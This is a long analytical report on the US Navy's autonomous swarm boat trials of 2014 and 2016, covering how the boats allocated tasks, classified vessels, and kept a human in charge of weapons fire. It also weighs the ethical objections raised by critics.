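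The weakness Brizzolara described seems to be a limit of the 2014 design rather than a recorded failure. He said the boats *might* all have gone after the first target, and he said it while presenting the software that replaced the old version. But the explanation is plausible, because there is no obvious reason why identical programs with the same information would choose different jobs.

### Recognizing and allocating tasks in 2016

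For the harbor patrol, the JPL engineers extended CARACaS so that it recognized "what tasks needed to be accomplished, given the current state of the world", as well as carrying them out (Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues, 2017). When a vessel appeared in the shared world model, the software created a job to inspect it, so an operator did not have to notice the vessel and send a boat.

The boats had four behaviors: searching the area for vessels (*Patrol*), keeping a record of the vessels' positions (*Track*), gathering information about their intent (*Inspect*), and following any that looked suspicious (*Trail*). Breaking Defense gives the same list with "classify" in place of Inspect. Defense One's *The US Navy's Autonomous Swarm Boats Can Now Decide What to Attack* has a subheading about boats surrounding and harassing an enemy, but the article itself describes tracking and trailing, and none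 of the four behaviors is encirclement.

In each cycle, the software updated the shared world model, used it to list the tasks required, allocated them among the boats, and had each boat carry out its share. When the situation changed, it made a new list and allocated the tasks again. According to Wolf and colleagues, this could happen when a vessel appeared or disappeared, or when a boat's health or availability changed. The table shows an imagined run with their four behaviors.

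| Event | Tasks the area now needs | What the team has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| No unknown vessels present | Patrol | How to spread four boats over the area |
| A vessel enters | Patrol, Track, Inspect | Which boat leaves its patrol to look |
| The vessel looks suspicious | Patrol, Track, Trail | Whether the same boat stays with it |
| The trailing boat's engine fails | Patrol, Track, Trail | Which of three boats takes over |
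| The vessel leaves | Patrol | How to spread three boats over the area |

The fourth row shows why a team needs to allocate tasks more than once. Without reallocation, nobody would follow a suspicious vessel after the boat assigned to it had an engine failure. Reallocation resembles CASPER's repair of a single boat's plan, except that a problem on one boat can change what every other boat does. The boats were not identical, so the best boat for a task could depend on speed or sensors as well as distance. After a boat received its task, the local motion planner still handled hazards and the rules of the road.

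Breaking Defense called the group a "hive mind", and the Office of Naval Research wrote that the boats "collaboratively determined" which of them would approach a vessel. Neither phrase identifies the method the boats used to divide the work, and neither does the public abstract by Wolf and colleagues. The abstract also gives no figures for response times, poor allocations or replanning times, although the full paper describes how the autonomy performed.

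ONR's wording fits several methods of dividing the work, so it is difficult to judge how robust the teamwork was. One boat could calculate the allocation and send it to the rest, but the team would need a replacement if that boat failed. Each boat could instead run the same calculation on its own copy of the record. That works without negotiation as long as the copies match, but if one is out of date, two boats might take the same job or each might leave it to the other. Boats could also bid for tasks, which handles mismatched records better but needs more messages.

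NASA JPL's *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016* (2016) describes the new software as "eliminating the need for an operator in the loop". Wolf and colleagues wrote, more exactly, that human intervention was never *required* to give the boats tasks during a mission. This is a considerable result for full-size boats using real sensors and radios, but it does not mean that nobody intervened, because the system supported a supervisor who monitored the mission and dealt with exceptions.

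### The runs with two intruders

Breaking Defense reported runs with two intruders, in which one boat shadowed the first, another went after the second, and two stayed on patrol. These runs are the best evidence that the group's behavior changed.

These runs used more than one intruder, so they could show whether the software sent too many boats after the first. An observer would not notice that mistake with a single intruder, but a second might enter an area with no boats in it. The 2016 software held some boats back, which kept them in position to respond.

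The demonstrations do not show how well the boats allocated work, because a simple rule, such as sending the nearest free boat and keeping the others on patrol, would have produced the same sequence. Brizzolara described the intruders as arriving one after the other, which is easier to handle than several appearing together, when each choice affects the next. He said that "some runs" had two intruders, but the report does not give the number of these runs or mention any in which the boats made a poor choice.

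Defense One also reported that the group could now assign different boats to different vessels. In the video that ONR released with the results, Brizzolara called cooperative decision-making a very challenging technical problem.

### A worked case with four boats

A small example shows the benefit of joint allocation. Suppose four boats are evenly spaced on a straight line between two intruders, which are five minutes' travel apart. Boats 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 2, 3 and 4 minutes from intruder one, and 4, 3, 2 and 1 minutes from intruder two. The intruders stay still, and all the boats move at the same speed.

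Under individual reaction, each boat heads for the nearest intruder in the record. Under joint allocation, the team sends one boat to each intruder, choosing the boats to minimize total travel time, and the others hold their patrol positions.

| When intruder two appears | Individual reaction | Joint allocation |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as intruder one | Boats 1 and 2 go to one, boats 3 and 4 to two. A boat reaches each in 1 minute, with none left on patrol | Boat 1 goes to one and boat 4 to two. Each takes 1 minute, with two boats left on patrol |
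| 1 minute later | All four have moved toward one. The nearest boat is now 2 minutes from two | Boat 4 is still 1 minute from two |
| 4 minutes later | All four have reached one. Every boat is 5 minutes from two | Boat 4 is still 1 minute from two |

When each boat reacts individually, the boats respond well to two intruders that arrive together on opposite sides, because they happen to split up, but they leave the patrol area empty. They reach the second intruder late if the first arrives earlier and draws all of them out of position, which an attacker could arrange with a decoy. The comparison also favors individual reaction because it assumes that boats will leave the first intruder for a nearer one. If they stay with the first, no boat reaches the second.

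In this layout, the nearest-boat rule gives the same answer as a joint calculation, but in other layouts it may not. Suppose boat 1 is 1 minute from intruder one and 2 minutes from intruder two, boat 2 is 2 minutes from intruder one and 5 minutes from intruder two, and the other boats are too far away to help. Sending the nearest boat to intruder one uses boat 1 and leaves boat 2 with a five-minute trip to intruder two. If boat 2 goes to intruder one and boat 1 goes to intruder two, both arrive in two minutes. This delays the response to intruder one by one minute but speeds up the response to intruder two by three, and the boats would not find this assignment if each looked only for its own nearest target.

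Joint allocation depends more heavily on the shared record. If the record lists intruder one twice in the original layout, the team sends boats 1 and 2 to the same vessel. When boat 4 leaves to meet intruder two, only boat 3 is still on patrol. If boat 4 drops out before intruder two arrives, the team has to detect the loss and send boat 3, which needs two minutes instead of one.

### A published planner for a similar problem

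*Model-predictive asset guarding by team of autonomous surface vehicles* (Raboin, Švec and colleagues, 2015), from the University of Maryland, describes a complete method for a related problem, in which boats guard a valuable target among civilian traffic and divide the work by negotiation. ONR grants helped fund the research. Tucker noted in his report on the James River that it overlapped with the Navy's experiment but was not directly related. The method is not the one CARACaS uses to allocate work, but it shows what such a method has to contain.

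The fullest description is a doctoral dissertation by Raboin (2015), *Model-Predictive Strategy Generation for Multi-Agent Pursuit-Evasion Games*. The boats have three kinds of task. They *guard* set positions around the target, *observe* passing vessels to learn whether they are hostile, and *delay* intruders by getting in their way. The team tries to maximize

$$t_{delay} = t_{arrival} - t_{alert}$$

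the time between the alert and the moment when an intruder first reaches the target. The idea is to give a response team, which the model leaves out, as long as possible to deal with the attack.

A boat can have several tasks at once. If one of them is to delay an intruder, the boat heads for a point where it can cut the intruder off. If it has only guard and observe tasks, it steers for a weighted average of the tasks' positions, so it may wait between a guard post and a vessel it needs to watch.

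The boats start with a division of guard posts and improve it through small exchanges called contracts. A boat can offer another boat one of its guard or observe tasks, or share a delay task so that both block the same intruder. Two boats that are each blocking an intruder can also swap tasks. Both boats must agree to an exchange, and only the boat that holds a task may give it away, so two other boats cannot reassign it at the same time.

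A boat chooses an exchange by simulating what would follow from each one. It doesn't know for certain which vessels are hostile or exactly where they are, so it samples several possible versions of the situation. In the main experiments it sampled five, simulated each for five seconds and used a quick formula to estimate the rest. It then picked the exchange with the longest expected delay.

The calculation is feasible because it considers only small exchanges. If any task can go to any set of boats, ten tasks and five boats allow $2^{50}$ divisions of work, about a million billion. With one exchange for each combination of task and boat, there are at most 50 to consider. But the team can get stuck with a division that no single exchange improves, even though a larger reshuffle would.

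Raboin compared this method with two simpler ones over 1,000 simulated runs. In the baseline, the boats waited at their posts until they identified an intruder, then took delay tasks by a fixed rule and never exchanged tasks. In the heuristic version, they exchanged tasks using rules of thumb, without simulating the results. The figures below are median delays for five boats facing three intruders in open water.

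| Method | Intruders that dodge | Intruders that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.0 seconds | 21.2 seconds |
| Heuristic exchanges | 10.1 seconds | 67.6 seconds |
| Simulated exchanges | 19.0 seconds | 158.3 seconds |

Simulation roughly doubled the delay against intruders that dodged, but this added only about ten seconds in an area about 100 meters in radius. The intruders' behavior affected the delay even more than the choice of method did. Intruders that never reversed direction got stuck circling the target with a boat alongside, and the delay rose to more than two and a half minutes.

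Poor communication weakened the teams. When each pair of boats had a 50% chance of losing contact each second, the average delay under the simulation method fell from 19.2 to 14.2 seconds, a drop of 26%. Under the heuristic method it fell from 10.1 to 6.0 seconds, a drop of 40%. Once the chance of losing contact passed one in ten, teams that exchanged tasks by rules of thumb did worse than teams that never exchanged them. ONR's low-bandwidth radio links would therefore matter a good deal to any method that relied on negotiation.

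The planner also performed worse when its assumptions about intruders were wrong. Boats that planned for timid intruders, which avoided collisions more cautiously and dodged less often, delayed them for a median of 36.9 seconds. Boats that planned for aggressive intruders delayed the same timid ones for only 10.2 seconds, slightly less than the heuristic method did.

All of this took place in simulation, and the boats predicted motion with the same model the simulator used, an advantage they would not have at sea. The simulator also let the boats decide in turn. Real boats decide at the same time, so two exchanges that each make sense alone could work badly together, and the boats might then reverse both and repeat the cycle. Raboin left that problem, and the protection of a moving ship, to future work. The 2016 demonstration used real radios in real waves, but it has no published results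 comparable to those for the Maryland planner.

### Choosing teams without one agreed picture

More recent trials on the water have used a different approach. In *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming*, Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin (2025) tested groups of small research boats in three scenarios, including protecting a high-value unit. The boats choose which of several teams to join without first having to agree about their surroundings.

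Each boat keeps a score, which Paine and colleagues call an opinion, for every team it could join. It sends these scores to its neighbors and adjusts its own in response. Leaving out a correction that keeps each boat's scores adding up to zero, boat $i$'s score for option $j$ changes at the rate

$$\dot z_{ij} = -d_i z_{ij} + u_i \sum_l S\!\left(\sum_k A_{ik}^{jl} z_{kl}\right) + b_{ij}(t)$$

The term with $d_i$ pulls the score back toward neutral. The middle term adds the influence of scores across the group. $A$ sets how much each score counts, $S$ limits the effect of extreme scores, and $u_i$ sets how much weight the boat gives the result. The last term, $b_{ij}$, is the boat's own evidence, such as being well placed to meet an intruder.

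The group stays undecided below a critical level of attention unless outside evidence sways it. Above that level, it settles into a pattern of choices, and the weights in $A$ determine whether the boats tend to agree or to spread across different teams. Just above the critical level, a small piece of evidence can decide the whole group's choices. Higher attention makes those choices more stable, so the boats are slower to change them when the situation changes.

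This could reduce the matching problem, because a boat can help its neighbors by sending a preference instead of a contact report. Paine and colleagues say that the method uses less bandwidth and works for larger groups. But each boat still needs good evidence of its own, and a preference does not identify the vessel that prompted it. A shared record like CARACaS's has an obvious advantage for a harbor patrol that must account for every vessel entering the area.

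### What people fixed before the boats began

In the 2016 demonstration, the Office of Naval Research and its partners chose the mission, the patrol area and the number of boats, and the boats divided the work among themselves. The software could identify a vessel that needed inspecting, but only because engineers had made inspection part of protecting a harbor.

People also wrote the boats' behaviors. The 2016 software included what Breaking Defense called a "behavior engine", which programmers used to build a library of complex patterns of action. Brizzolara expected later missions to use whichever behaviors they needed from a large library. A boat could therefore choose between trailing a vessel and staying on patrol, but it could not create new tactics.

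In 2014 Brizzolara told reporters that the software's logic followed *concepts of operations*, which describe how a force intends to carry out a mission. According to Anderson, Brizzolara called building in the Navy's more detailed tactics and procedures "a future goal".

People must also set the priorities that the software uses to divide the work. Sending the nearest boat to inspect a vessel is quick but may leave a gap in the patrol, so they must decide how much each matters. These choices are public for Raboin's planner. The developer specifies the three kinds of task, the starting positions and the aim of delaying intruders. A genetic algorithm then tunes 12 settings over 150 rounds of simulated attacks, repeatedly selecting and combining the best-performing sets of numbers. The public abstract on CARACaS does not include the equivalent priorities.

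The behaviors loaded in the library could matter more than any choice the boats made. In 2016, when the boats recognized an enemy vessel, they tracked and trailed it. Breaking Defense reported that recognition could also have triggered an "attack" behavior if one had been loaded.

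## Who decided that a vessel was suspicious

On the James River, people chose the vessel the boats pursued. On the Chesapeake Bay, software chose it by comparing camera images with boat types that people had already labeled "enemy" or "friendly". A supervisor could override the result.

Press accounts of both trials tend to merge *detection* (noticing a vessel), *classification* (judging whether it is harmless or suspicious), and *designation* (naming it as the one to intercept or engage). A boat's radar can detect a ferry that nobody has classified, and a commander can designate a vessel that the boats' sensors have not yet detected.

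### The helicopter and the laptop in 2014

In Tucker's account, the helicopter crew saw the intruder first, and the boats detected it with their own sensors only after someone had relayed messages to them. The crew also judged it suspicious, apparently from the way it was moving.

Reports differ on who passed the target to the boats. Popular Science says the helicopter designated it. Golson's 2014 Wired article, *The Navy's Building Little Autonomous Boats to Defend Its Ships*, describes an operator with a laptop who tells the boats which craft to protect and which to attack. This operator could be on another ship, in a helicopter or well away from the action, so both reports may describe the same person. Tucker's relayed messages suggest instead that the crew reported the boat and somebody else entered it on the laptop.

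In December 2016, when ONR presented the newer software, Defense One reported that in 2014 "a human had to tell the robots which vessel to swarm". The same month, Breaking Defense wrote that the 2014 boats detected and reacted to threats without human intervention.

Both statements can be partly true because they concern different steps. The boats detected the intruder with their own sensors, and those under software control reacted without anyone steering them, but somebody had to choose the vessel between those two steps. *US Navy unveils fleet of unmanned patrol boats*, an Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor, describes this division correctly when it reports Brizzolara as saying that the boats decide their own movements "once they're alerted to a threat".

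Breaking Defense also wrote that the 2014 boats reached a consensus on what they saw, but boats can agree on a vessel's position without any of them assessing whether it is dangerous.

Strong evidence indicates that a person designated the suspicious vessel in 2014. Reports from both 2014 and 2016 describe it this way, which matches what Klunder told reporters about the Navy's policy. The conflicting phrase, "without human intervention," comes from a one-sentence summary of the 2014 trial in a 2016 article about a different trial.

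### The label in 2016

For the harbor patrol, programmers taught the boats to recognize several types of "enemy" and "friendly" watercraft, according to Breaking Defense. When the software labeled a vessel as an enemy type, the label triggered the behaviors for tracking and trailing it. The boats let friendly types pass. A caption in the Navy magazine All Hands describes scenarios designed to "identify, trail or track a target of interest".

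The boats could label a vessel and pursue it without a person acting in between, so classification and designation had become a single step. Moore, a reporter for the trade magazine WorkBoat, wrote that ONR officials used "perception" to mean this ability to detect a possible intruder and decide to follow it.

| Step | James River, 2014 | Chesapeake Bay, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Helicopter crew, then the boats' radar and infrared | The boats' own sensors |
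| Classification | Helicopter crew, apparently from the vessel's movement | Software, from images taken by a boat sent to look |
| Designation | A person | Software, through the label, unless the supervisor changed it |

The supervisor could override the software and relabel a contact as friend or foe. If the software had labeled a harmless workboat as a foe, correcting the label would remove the boat's reason to follow it. Relabeling an enemy that the software had marked as a friend should start the pursuit. This second mistake is probably harder to catch, because the supervisor can see a boat following the wrong vessel, whereas an enemy that the boats let through looks like normal traffic.

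Klunder's 2014 assurances fit the 2016 arrangement only if read narrowly. De Luce quoted him as saying that a person is always in the loop when the Navy designates a target and destroys it. The 2016 boats had no attack behavior, so their labeling of vessels did not conflict with that. Golson quoted a broader promise of a human in the loop for "any kind of designation, any kind of targeting". Software that labels a vessel an enemy and sends a boat after it makes a kind of designation. ONR has not publicly explained whether the policy changed or whether Klunder had only ever meant targets for weapons.

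### How software recognizes a boat

*The Navy's New Robot Boats Swarm the Enemy on Their Own* (2017), a Wired article, reports that the Navy did not elaborate on how the boats would identify an intruder. Its suggestion that they might check images against a database of boat types is a guess. Brizzolara told reporters that his team had looked at a relatively large number of target-recognition methods and that adapting them to the sea "was not straightforward". The team ended up with a method made specifically for watercraft.

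Recognition software of this kind generally starts by searching the whole image for anything shaped like a vessel and drawing a box around it. It then crops the image to that box, which removes most of the water and sky, and scales the result to a standard size. A program trained on labeled photographs scores the crop against each class it was trained on. *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (2025) describes a similar division of work for a drone that has to find one known vessel. The drone's software detects vessels with a neural network retrained on pictures of ships, and combines the network with older image-processing techniques to identify the right one. Many recent programs find and classify a vessel in a single pass.

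One image is rarely enough, so the software can combine several. Let $E$ stand for "enemy type", $F$ for "friendly type" and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the images. If the images are independent of one another, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(F \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(F)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid E)}{P(x_i \mid F)}$$

Suppose the two types are equally common, and each image is four times as likely to come from an enemy type as from a friendly one. One image gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that the vessel is an enemy type. Three images give odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%.

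Successive video frames are far from independent, however. Thirty frames from one second show the same side of the boat in the same glare, and if the software misreads the first, it will probably misread the rest. A view from another angle adds much more, and a group of boats can view a vessel from two angles at once. Hollinger, Mitra and Sukhatme (2011), in *Active Classification*, studied how an underwater vehicle should choose its viewpoints, using computer-generated solid shapes and sonar inspection of ship hulls. Choosing informative views cut the number needed by up to 80% compared with passive viewing.

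### Distance, waves and haze

A distant boat shows little detail in a camera image, which makes it hard for software to identify. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, an eight-meter boat seen from the side spans about 67 pixels at 200 meters, 27 at 500 meters and 13 at 1,000 meters. If the boat is heading straight for the camera, only its bow is visible. A bow 2.5 meters wide covers about eight pixels at 500 meters, hardly enough to tell one small craft from another. This is probably why the 2016 swarm sent one boat to take a closer look.

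A zoom lens puts more pixels on the vessel, but it narrows the view and magnifies every movement of the boat carrying it. Even without zoom, a two-degree pitch of that boat shifts the picture by about 58 pixels, roughly twice the target's apparent length at 500 meters. The target also rolls and pitches, so its outline keeps changing, and a wave may hide the hull. *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026), which describes a collection of visible and infrared images of civilian vessels, identifies fishing boats as hard cases because they tilt sharply in the water and give off little heat.

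Haze scatters light between the vessel and the camera, which washes out the difference between the hull and its background. A standard approximation for the contrast that remains at distance $R$ is

$$C = C_0 \, e^{-3.9R/V}$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast close up and $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which a dark object fades to 2% of its contrast. With a visibility of four kilometers, a vessel keeps about 61% of its contrast at 500 meters and 38% at one kilometer. A person might still see it easily, but the details that separate one type of hull from another go first.

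Ripples, clouds and wakes can also cause false and missed detections, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey that covers ships in remote-sensing images. The survey recommends combining infrared and ordinary images, because each compensates for the other's weaknesses in poor light and rough seas.

### Vessel type and intent

The 2016 trial tested whether software could recognize known types of boat. The online magazine Motherboard wrote that researchers had "tilted the scales slightly" by giving the boats images of "enemy" vessels in advance. Such a test provides little evidence of whether software can detect that the people aboard a vessel mean harm.

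The difference matters most for the kind of attack the Navy had in mind. A system like this would have flagged the boat that hit the Cole only if its type had been on the enemy list, and it would then have flagged every harmless boat of that type too. The problem persists. Reifschneider notes in *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) that Houthi forces have attacked ships in the Red Sea with converted fishing boats that resemble those working the same coast every day.

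It is also unclear what the software did with a vessel that matched neither list. A classifier with only two labels must assign one of them, even to a boat unlike anything in its training images. A more cautious design would include an "unknown" label and refer those cases to the supervisor. None of the published accounts mentions such a label, although ONR used the term "suspicious", which suggests more doubt than "enemy" does.

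Sources conflict on whether the boats judged intent. Wolf and colleagues wrote that the system could inspect vessels "to infer intent". Defense One reported that the boats could evaluate a vessel by its behavior, such as how close it was getting to a port or ship, but that this capability "was not demonstrated in the recent tests".

These statements may be compatible. Wolf and colleagues were describing the purpose of the Inspect behavior, and software can "infer intent" in a limited sense by recognizing a hull and looking up whether that type counts as hostile. The news reports all describe the judgment in the trial as based on images. Unless the full JPL paper reports a test of behavior, it is safer to assume that the judgment relied only on images.

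The helicopter crew in 2014 may therefore have used better evidence than the software did two years later. The crew reacted to a boat that was coming too close, which an attacker has to do. But movement is also ambiguous, since ferries, fishermen and tourists all approach ships and harbors for ordinary reasons. Reifschneider combined the two kinds of evidence by checking whether a vessel moved as expected for the type a camera had assigned to it. The check still raised an alarm on 4.9% of harmless approaches, and on 12.3% of those by recreational craft. He recommends it for deciding which alerts to look at first, not for intercepting vessels automatically.

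### How often the software was wrong

ONR's releases, the news reports and the abstract by Wolf and colleagues give no error rate for the 2016 classifications. Brizzolara, the program's manager, said that the method "works very well" but gave no figure. The number of vessels that the boats classified is not public.

That number would matter even if the boats made no mistakes. After 20 classifications without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 classifications without an error.

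Results from the past two years give a rough idea of what the technique can do now. Reifschneider trained three recognition programs on 22,804 images and tested them on pictures taken from shore. The programs detected undisguised uncrewed boats 91–96% of the time and classified them correctly 84–96% of the time. Those are good results for small craft, but the collection contained only 261 images of uncrewed boats, and a camera on shore does not pitch and roll as one on a boat does.

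Larger vessels seen from above are easier to classify. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) used satellite images to sort vessels and barges by type, and reports a combined accuracy score of 0.965 out of 1 for bulk carriers. It also reports 0.95 for cargo ships, but the test set contained only two of them.

High scores can also drop in a stricter test. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026), a paper on recognizing ships by their underwater sound, repeated an earlier experiment that had reported 95% accuracy. The program reached 99% on the recordings it had trained on but only 62% on new ones. Gaps like this often arise when short clips from one recording are in both the training set and the test set, so that the program can score well by memorizing. Reifschneider guarded against this by keeping near-identical images and frames from the same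 video in the same set. The 2016 trial may have had the same problem, because the public record does not show whether the "enemy" boats in the water also appeared in the training pictures.

### Ten false alarms for each true one

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when hostile vessels are rare. Suppose 200 vessels enter a harbor, one of them is hostile, and the software is right 95% of the time about hostile and harmless vessels alike. It will flag the hostile one with a probability of 0.95. It will also flag 5% of the 199 harmless ones, or about ten. The chance that any particular alarm is right is

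$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 199} \approx 0.09$$

The table compares this with some variations.

| Case | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 vessels, 1 hostile, 95% accuracy | 0.95 | 9.95 | 9% |
| Same traffic, 99% accuracy | 0.99 | 1.99 | 33% |
| Same traffic, 95% accuracy, two independent checks must agree | 0.90 | 0.50 | 64% |
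| 20 vessels, 10 hostile, 95% accuracy | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |

Requiring two checks to agree greatly reduces false alarms, but it raises the chance of missing the hostile vessel from 5% to about 10%. The checks also have to be independent, and a second image from the same camera usually isn't. A person looking at the picture is a more independent check, because people and software tend to make different mistakes.

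How serious a false alarm is depends on what follows it. If the 200 vessels arrive over 12 hours and a boat trails each suspect for half an hour, the 11 or so false alarms take up about five and a half hours of one boat's time. That is manageable, but a false alarm would be far more serious if the label led to force. Under the 2016 scheme, the inspections would take more time than the false alarms. At ten minutes each, inspecting 200 vessels would use 33 of the 48 boat-hours that four boats can supply in 12 hours, before any boat had followed a suspect.

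If all 199 harmless vessels were recreational craft and set off alarms at the 12.3% rate that Reifschneider measured, there would be about 24 false alarms instead of ten. The rate in a real harbor could be quite different, because he measured it on a week of position reports that vessels broadcast, which leaves out the many small boats without a transmitter.

The runs on the Chesapeake Bay were probably closer to the last row of the table. ONR staged them to show boats responding to intruders, and some runs had two. Software that was right 95% of the time would have looked almost flawless there, because so many of the arriving vessels were "enemies". In a working harbor, most of the vessels the same software pursued would have been harmless.

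## Who decided to confront a vessel or fire on it

Before anyone shoots at a suspicious vessel, a patrol boat can approach, track or trail it, warn it with light and sound, block or surround it, and disable it. The two trials used different steps, and people started some of them while software started others.

National Defense Magazine (2014) wrote that the August trial on the James River tested whether the boats could swarm around a hostile ship and "disable it". The other reports on the trial do not describe the boats disabling a vessel, so the magazine may have meant only that the intruder could no longer reach the ship the boats were guarding.

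| Step | James River, 2014 | Chesapeake Bay, 2016 | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Yes, on a person's order | Yes, software chose the boat and sent it | De Luce; Office of Naval Research |
| Track | Yes, after someone raised the alert | Yes, the software's "enemy" label started it | Tucker; Breaking Defense |
| Trail | No report | Yes, started by the same label | Breaking Defense |
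| Warn | Yes, but no report of who started it | No report | Tucker |
| Block or encircle | Yes, probably on a person's order | In a subheading only | Tucker; Defense One |
| Disable | One unconfirmed report | No report | National Defense Magazine |
| Fire | No | No report, and no attack behavior loaded | De Luce; Breaking Defense |

### Guns, lights and a microwave weapon

According to Tucker, the boats on the James River carried loudspeakers, flashing lights, a .50-caliber machine gun and a microwave weapon for confronting a vessel. De Luce wrote only that the boats can carry guns, lights and sound equipment. Neither writer mentions ammunition.

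Tucker also calls the microwave device a "heat ray". That term usually means a weapon that heats people's skin until they move away, but other microwave weapons disrupt electronics and might stop a boat's engine. Pentagon policy treats force against people differently from force against equipment. Tucker does not report that anyone switched the device on.

The boats used the lights and loudspeakers, but it is unclear who turned them on. Brizzolara told Vice by email that a human is always in the loop for engaging an enemy, "whether through non-lethal or lethal effects". If he counted a loudspeaker warning as a non-lethal effect, a person must have started it. In its release, the Office of Naval Research made a narrower promise that covers only weapons fire.

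A person probably ordered the encirclement too. The Washington Times (2014) reported that Klunder told reporters the boats could hold a defensive posture and turn offensive "when called upon". The software then worked out the maneuver for the boats it controlled, though people may have been driving many of the others. The Christian Science Monitor reported that whether the boats encircled or blocked a vessel depended on its movements and those of other vessels nearby.

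Accounts differ on how the confrontation ended. Tucker and De Luce describe boats holding the intruder while the ship moved on. Two years later, Defense One reported that the boats could escort a threatening vessel away from a friendly one. The earlier accounts are more reliable because both reporters wrote about the 2014 trial itself, soon after ONR's briefing.

Federal News Network's *Office of Naval Research rolls out new technology* (2015) reproduces a Navy caption that mentions "escort, intercept and engage scenarios". Engaging a target normally means using a weapon against it, but nobody fired, so the "engage" scenarios may have consisted of little more than the warnings and the encirclement.

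### "Harass" and "attack" in 2016

None of the four behaviors loaded in 2016 matches the phrase "surround, and harass" in Defense One's subheading. A U.S. Navy caption from 30 September describes several inflatables that "close in on a contact of interest", so more than one boat sometimes approached. A crew followed by several uncrewed boats might well consider it harassment, but the published accounts do not mention warnings or blocking, and a vessel being trailed can still go where it likes.

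Motherboard and Breaking Defense both report that the boats had no attack behavior loaded. Motherboard adds that ONR could in theory order a boat to attack an identified enemy automatically, but that these boats did not have the option "this time". The two reports may draw on the same briefing, so they may not be independent.

Neither report explains what the attack behavior left out in 2016 would have done. Both also use "attack" for one of the two things the 2014 boats could do, and those boats surrounded a vessel without shooting. The omitted behavior may therefore have been an interception like the one on the James River. It may also be that nobody had yet written an attack behavior for the new software.

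The software could not choose to attack, because its library contained no attack behavior. But people had set that limit for one trial. If programmers later added an attack behavior, the label that sent a boat to follow a vessel could make it attack that vessel.

### The rule that a sailor must start any gunfire

According to ONR's 2014 release, any weapons fire "would need to be initiated by a Sailor supervising the mission". This was how the Navy meant to use armed boats, but the trial did not test it. Brizzolara told Vice that the demonstration had not focused on firing or on *rules of engagement*, the orders that define when a force may use its weapons. He said later demonstrations could include both, and that further operational details were classified. A Navy employee told Vice that the service's lawyers were still working on the rules for autonomous boats.

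Freedberg pressed ONR on when people could trust a robot to fire a weapon, and officials told him they had not yet addressed the question. He thought someone should address it soon, because Klunder expected a full-scale operational demonstration within a year. But he reported that at least one expert had given him more reassuring answers than readers might expect.

ONR's admission is consistent with Klunder's statement that a human is always in the loop when the Navy designates and destroys a target. If a sailor makes every decision to fire, ONR does not yet need to know when a robot could make it. This also means that Klunder's promise was a policy, which the Navy could change without changing the boats, and did not rest on any finding about what the software could judge.

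The word "initiate" could describe different arrangements. A sailor might aim the gun and press a button for every burst, or might approve one vessel as a target and leave the software to aim and choose when to fire. De Luce's wording, that the boats could fire if a sailor ordered them to, fits the second arrangement at least as well. A person decides whom to shoot in both cases, but in the second the situation may change between the order and the shot. For example, the target might stop, or a ferry might pass behind it.

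In ONR's video, as Vice quotes it, Klunder described deciding whether to give a vessel another warning or tell its crew that they had come too close and that the Navy would now destroy their boat. Vice's reporter objected that coming too close is a poor reason to destroy a vessel, and it is certainly weak evidence of hostility by itself.

The attack on the Cole shows the opposite danger, that a crew may hold fire against a real attacker. Petty Officer Jennifer Kundrack, who survived it, said the crew would have been in trouble for shooting at the boat, because the men aboard had not fired on them. According to Vice, the Navy later gave ships more freedom to defend themselves, although the specific changes are classified. Autonomous boats might have met the attackers farther from the ship, but someone would still have needed the authority to fire and a reason to think the men in the boat were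 hostile.

### Sharkey's and Bolton's objections

Noel Sharkey, a British artificial intelligence researcher, called autonomy the last red line for armed drones. He argued that fully autonomous weapons would spread as quickly as remotely piloted ones had. Sharkey was talking about aircraft and gave this warning in May 2014, before the boat trial. Tucker later included it in his report on the boats.

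His argument about proliferation applies well to CARACaS. Klunder said the parts for a kit cost about $2,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and the kit fits boats that both navies and smugglers can buy. The software is the hard part to copy. ONR's rule on gunfire binds only the US Navy, so another force that built similar boats could let them fire without a sailor's decision.

Matthew Bolton, a political scientist at Pace University, objected on moral and legal grounds. He told Tucker that it is often extremely hard to tell a fighter from a civilian in modern combat, and that doing so takes a soldier's wisdom and judgment, which nobody should hand to a machine. He called "death by algorithm" a violation of a person's right to life, dignity and due process. He cited as a precedent the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which kill without direct human control.

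Taken literally, Bolton's objection doesn't apply to a boat whose gun only a sailor can fire. But part of it applies to the 2016 trial, in which software classified vessels as friends or enemies and acted on the result. Bolton wanted people in charge because the two are hard to tell apart, and that problem arises well before any decision to shoot.

Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control doubted that a promise of restraint would last. He told Vice that if militaries deploy systems that can select and engage targets on their own, they will face strong pressure to use that ability in any real fight. Steven Omohundro, a computer scientist, expected competition to push weapons toward more autonomy, but he thought good design could reduce the dangers. He worried especially about hackers or enemies taking control of such weapons. A sailor's veto would help little against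 that, because an intruder in the system might be able to send the firing order himself.

### Whether control of the trigger is enough

When a sailor decides only whether to fire, software has already picked out one vessel from the traffic, labelled it an enemy and sent boats toward it. The vessel's crew may react to the boats by speeding up or turning sharply, and the sailor may take this as a sign of guilt. Meanwhile, there may be nobody watching the vessels that the software did not flag.

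The best reply is that approaching a vessel is reversible. If the software sends a boat toward a fishing crew by mistake, the supervisor can call it back, and the crew has lost little. Approaching early also leaves more time to think. If an intruder 2,000 meters from a ship heads straight for it at 30 knots, it will arrive in 130 seconds. A guard boat that leaves the ship immediately at the same speed meets the intruder 1,000 meters out, with 65 seconds left for warnings and a decision. If a sailor first takes 30 seconds to approve the approach, the boats meet about 770 meters out, with 50 seconds left.

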